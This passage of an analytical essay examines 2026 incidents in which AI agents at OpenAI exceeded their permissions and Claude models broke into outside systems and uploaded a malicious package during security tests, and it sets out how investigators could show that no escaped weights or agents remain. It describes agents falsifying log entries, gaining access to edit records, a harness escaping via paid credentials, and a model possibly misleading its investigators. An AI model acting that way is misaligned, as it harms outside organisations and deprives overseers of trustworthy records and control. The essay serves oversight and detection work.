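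Both sides may also have asked too narrow a question, because an agent's harness could leave without the weights and keep running outside if it had working credentials for a model. It would then be a hosted agent, and the model's provider would have a record of every request. By 28 July, OpenAI (2026) had deactivated and encrypted the research model, so a harness that depended on it would have stopped getting responses. But GPT-5.6 Sol was a commercial product, and a harness could use it through a paid account. To find the harness, OpenAI would have to examine how accounts were used, because ordinary customers send requests too.

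### What Anthropic found when it looked back

Nine days after OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had reached the internet during security tests and broken into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic found these cases by reviewing its test transcripts.

In a fuller assessment in September, Anthropic said testers had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access. The company judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, and it found no attempt at concealment.

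In one of the incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Such a package stays available after the test ends until somebody removes it, and anyone who has installed it by then has a copy. Stopping Claude does not remove those copies. In this respect the package is much like a leaked weights file, but it contains ordinary software, which cannot plan or adapt. The owners of affected machines can delete their copies if they know what to look for, and the repository's download records may show how many copies to expect.

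Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic used AI agents to scan 141,000 transcripts for incidents and at first missed a fourth case. The first search therefore found at most three-quarters of the cases, although the models had not tried to hide anything. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no others. The larger search is better evidence, but its value depends on how often it would recognise an incident, and scanning more transcripts does not by itself improve that rate.

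### Unauthorised agents inside a company

Agents should be easier for a company to find on its own machines, where it can inspect every process and log. METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May, judged that rogue deployments inside the leading companies could not have survived a serious effort to shut them down. It also documented dozens of cases of agents misbehaving, according to The Decoder.

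OpenAI had started the July runs itself and the agents only exceeded their permissions, so the incident was not quite a rogue deployment in METR's sense. It still fits METR's judgement, which concerns what happens once a company makes a serious effort. Once OpenAI did, it began stopping the runs within hours and had blocked new ones by the next day. But OpenAI had signs of trouble in May, June and early July and did not make that effort then.

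By 23 July, OpenAI staff had reported that all work involving the research model's family was shut down and the weights were locked away. But on 29 July they found and shut down one more checkpoint, a saved version of a model from the same family, which had been receiving little traffic. Nothing suggests that an agent had hidden it. If a company can overlook one of its own models for six days during an emergency, outsiders searching the whole internet should expect to overlook more.

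### What would count as proof of absence

Nobody can prove that no copy of a file exists anywhere, but a company can show that a particular file could not have left by a particular route. The best evidence would be a measurement of all the data that left the systems holding the weights. If a usable copy of a model needs at least 500 gigabytes, even after compression, and only 40 gigabytes went out during the whole period, no complete copy left over that network. The company would also need access logs for every place where it stored the weights and a record of any removed drives.

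These records must come from equipment that the agents could not alter. Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they studied. The falsified entries they noticed were small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones. Most of the transcripts were also missing some activity, largely because of ordinary resets. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained enough access to edit or delete messages.

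The investigators also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. They caught it making errors, and could not rule out that it had misled them about how the agents behaved, some of which were other instances of itself. A search for escaped copies should use several unrelated models and have people check a sample by hand.

Investigators can measure how good their search is by planting invented incidents. They could add 200 realistic ones to the transcripts without telling the people or models doing the search. If the search finds 190 of them and no real incidents, it would probably have caught about 95 per cent of similar real incidents. It might still miss incidents unlike any the investigators invented.

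To check for running agents, the company should match every copy of the model in use to a person who can explain why it is running. It should also replace every credential the agents could have reached, then watch for attempts to use the old ones, which would suggest that something is still active. Outside owners would need to rebuild any machines the agents controlled, as Hugging Face did. After that, each month of monitoring that finds no activity makes a surviving agent less likely.

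OpenAI could supply much of this evidence for July. An independent team could extend the METR and Redwood investigation to the week after 13 July, test whether any of the 956 secrets gave access to systems where OpenAI stored weights, and publish how much data left those systems.
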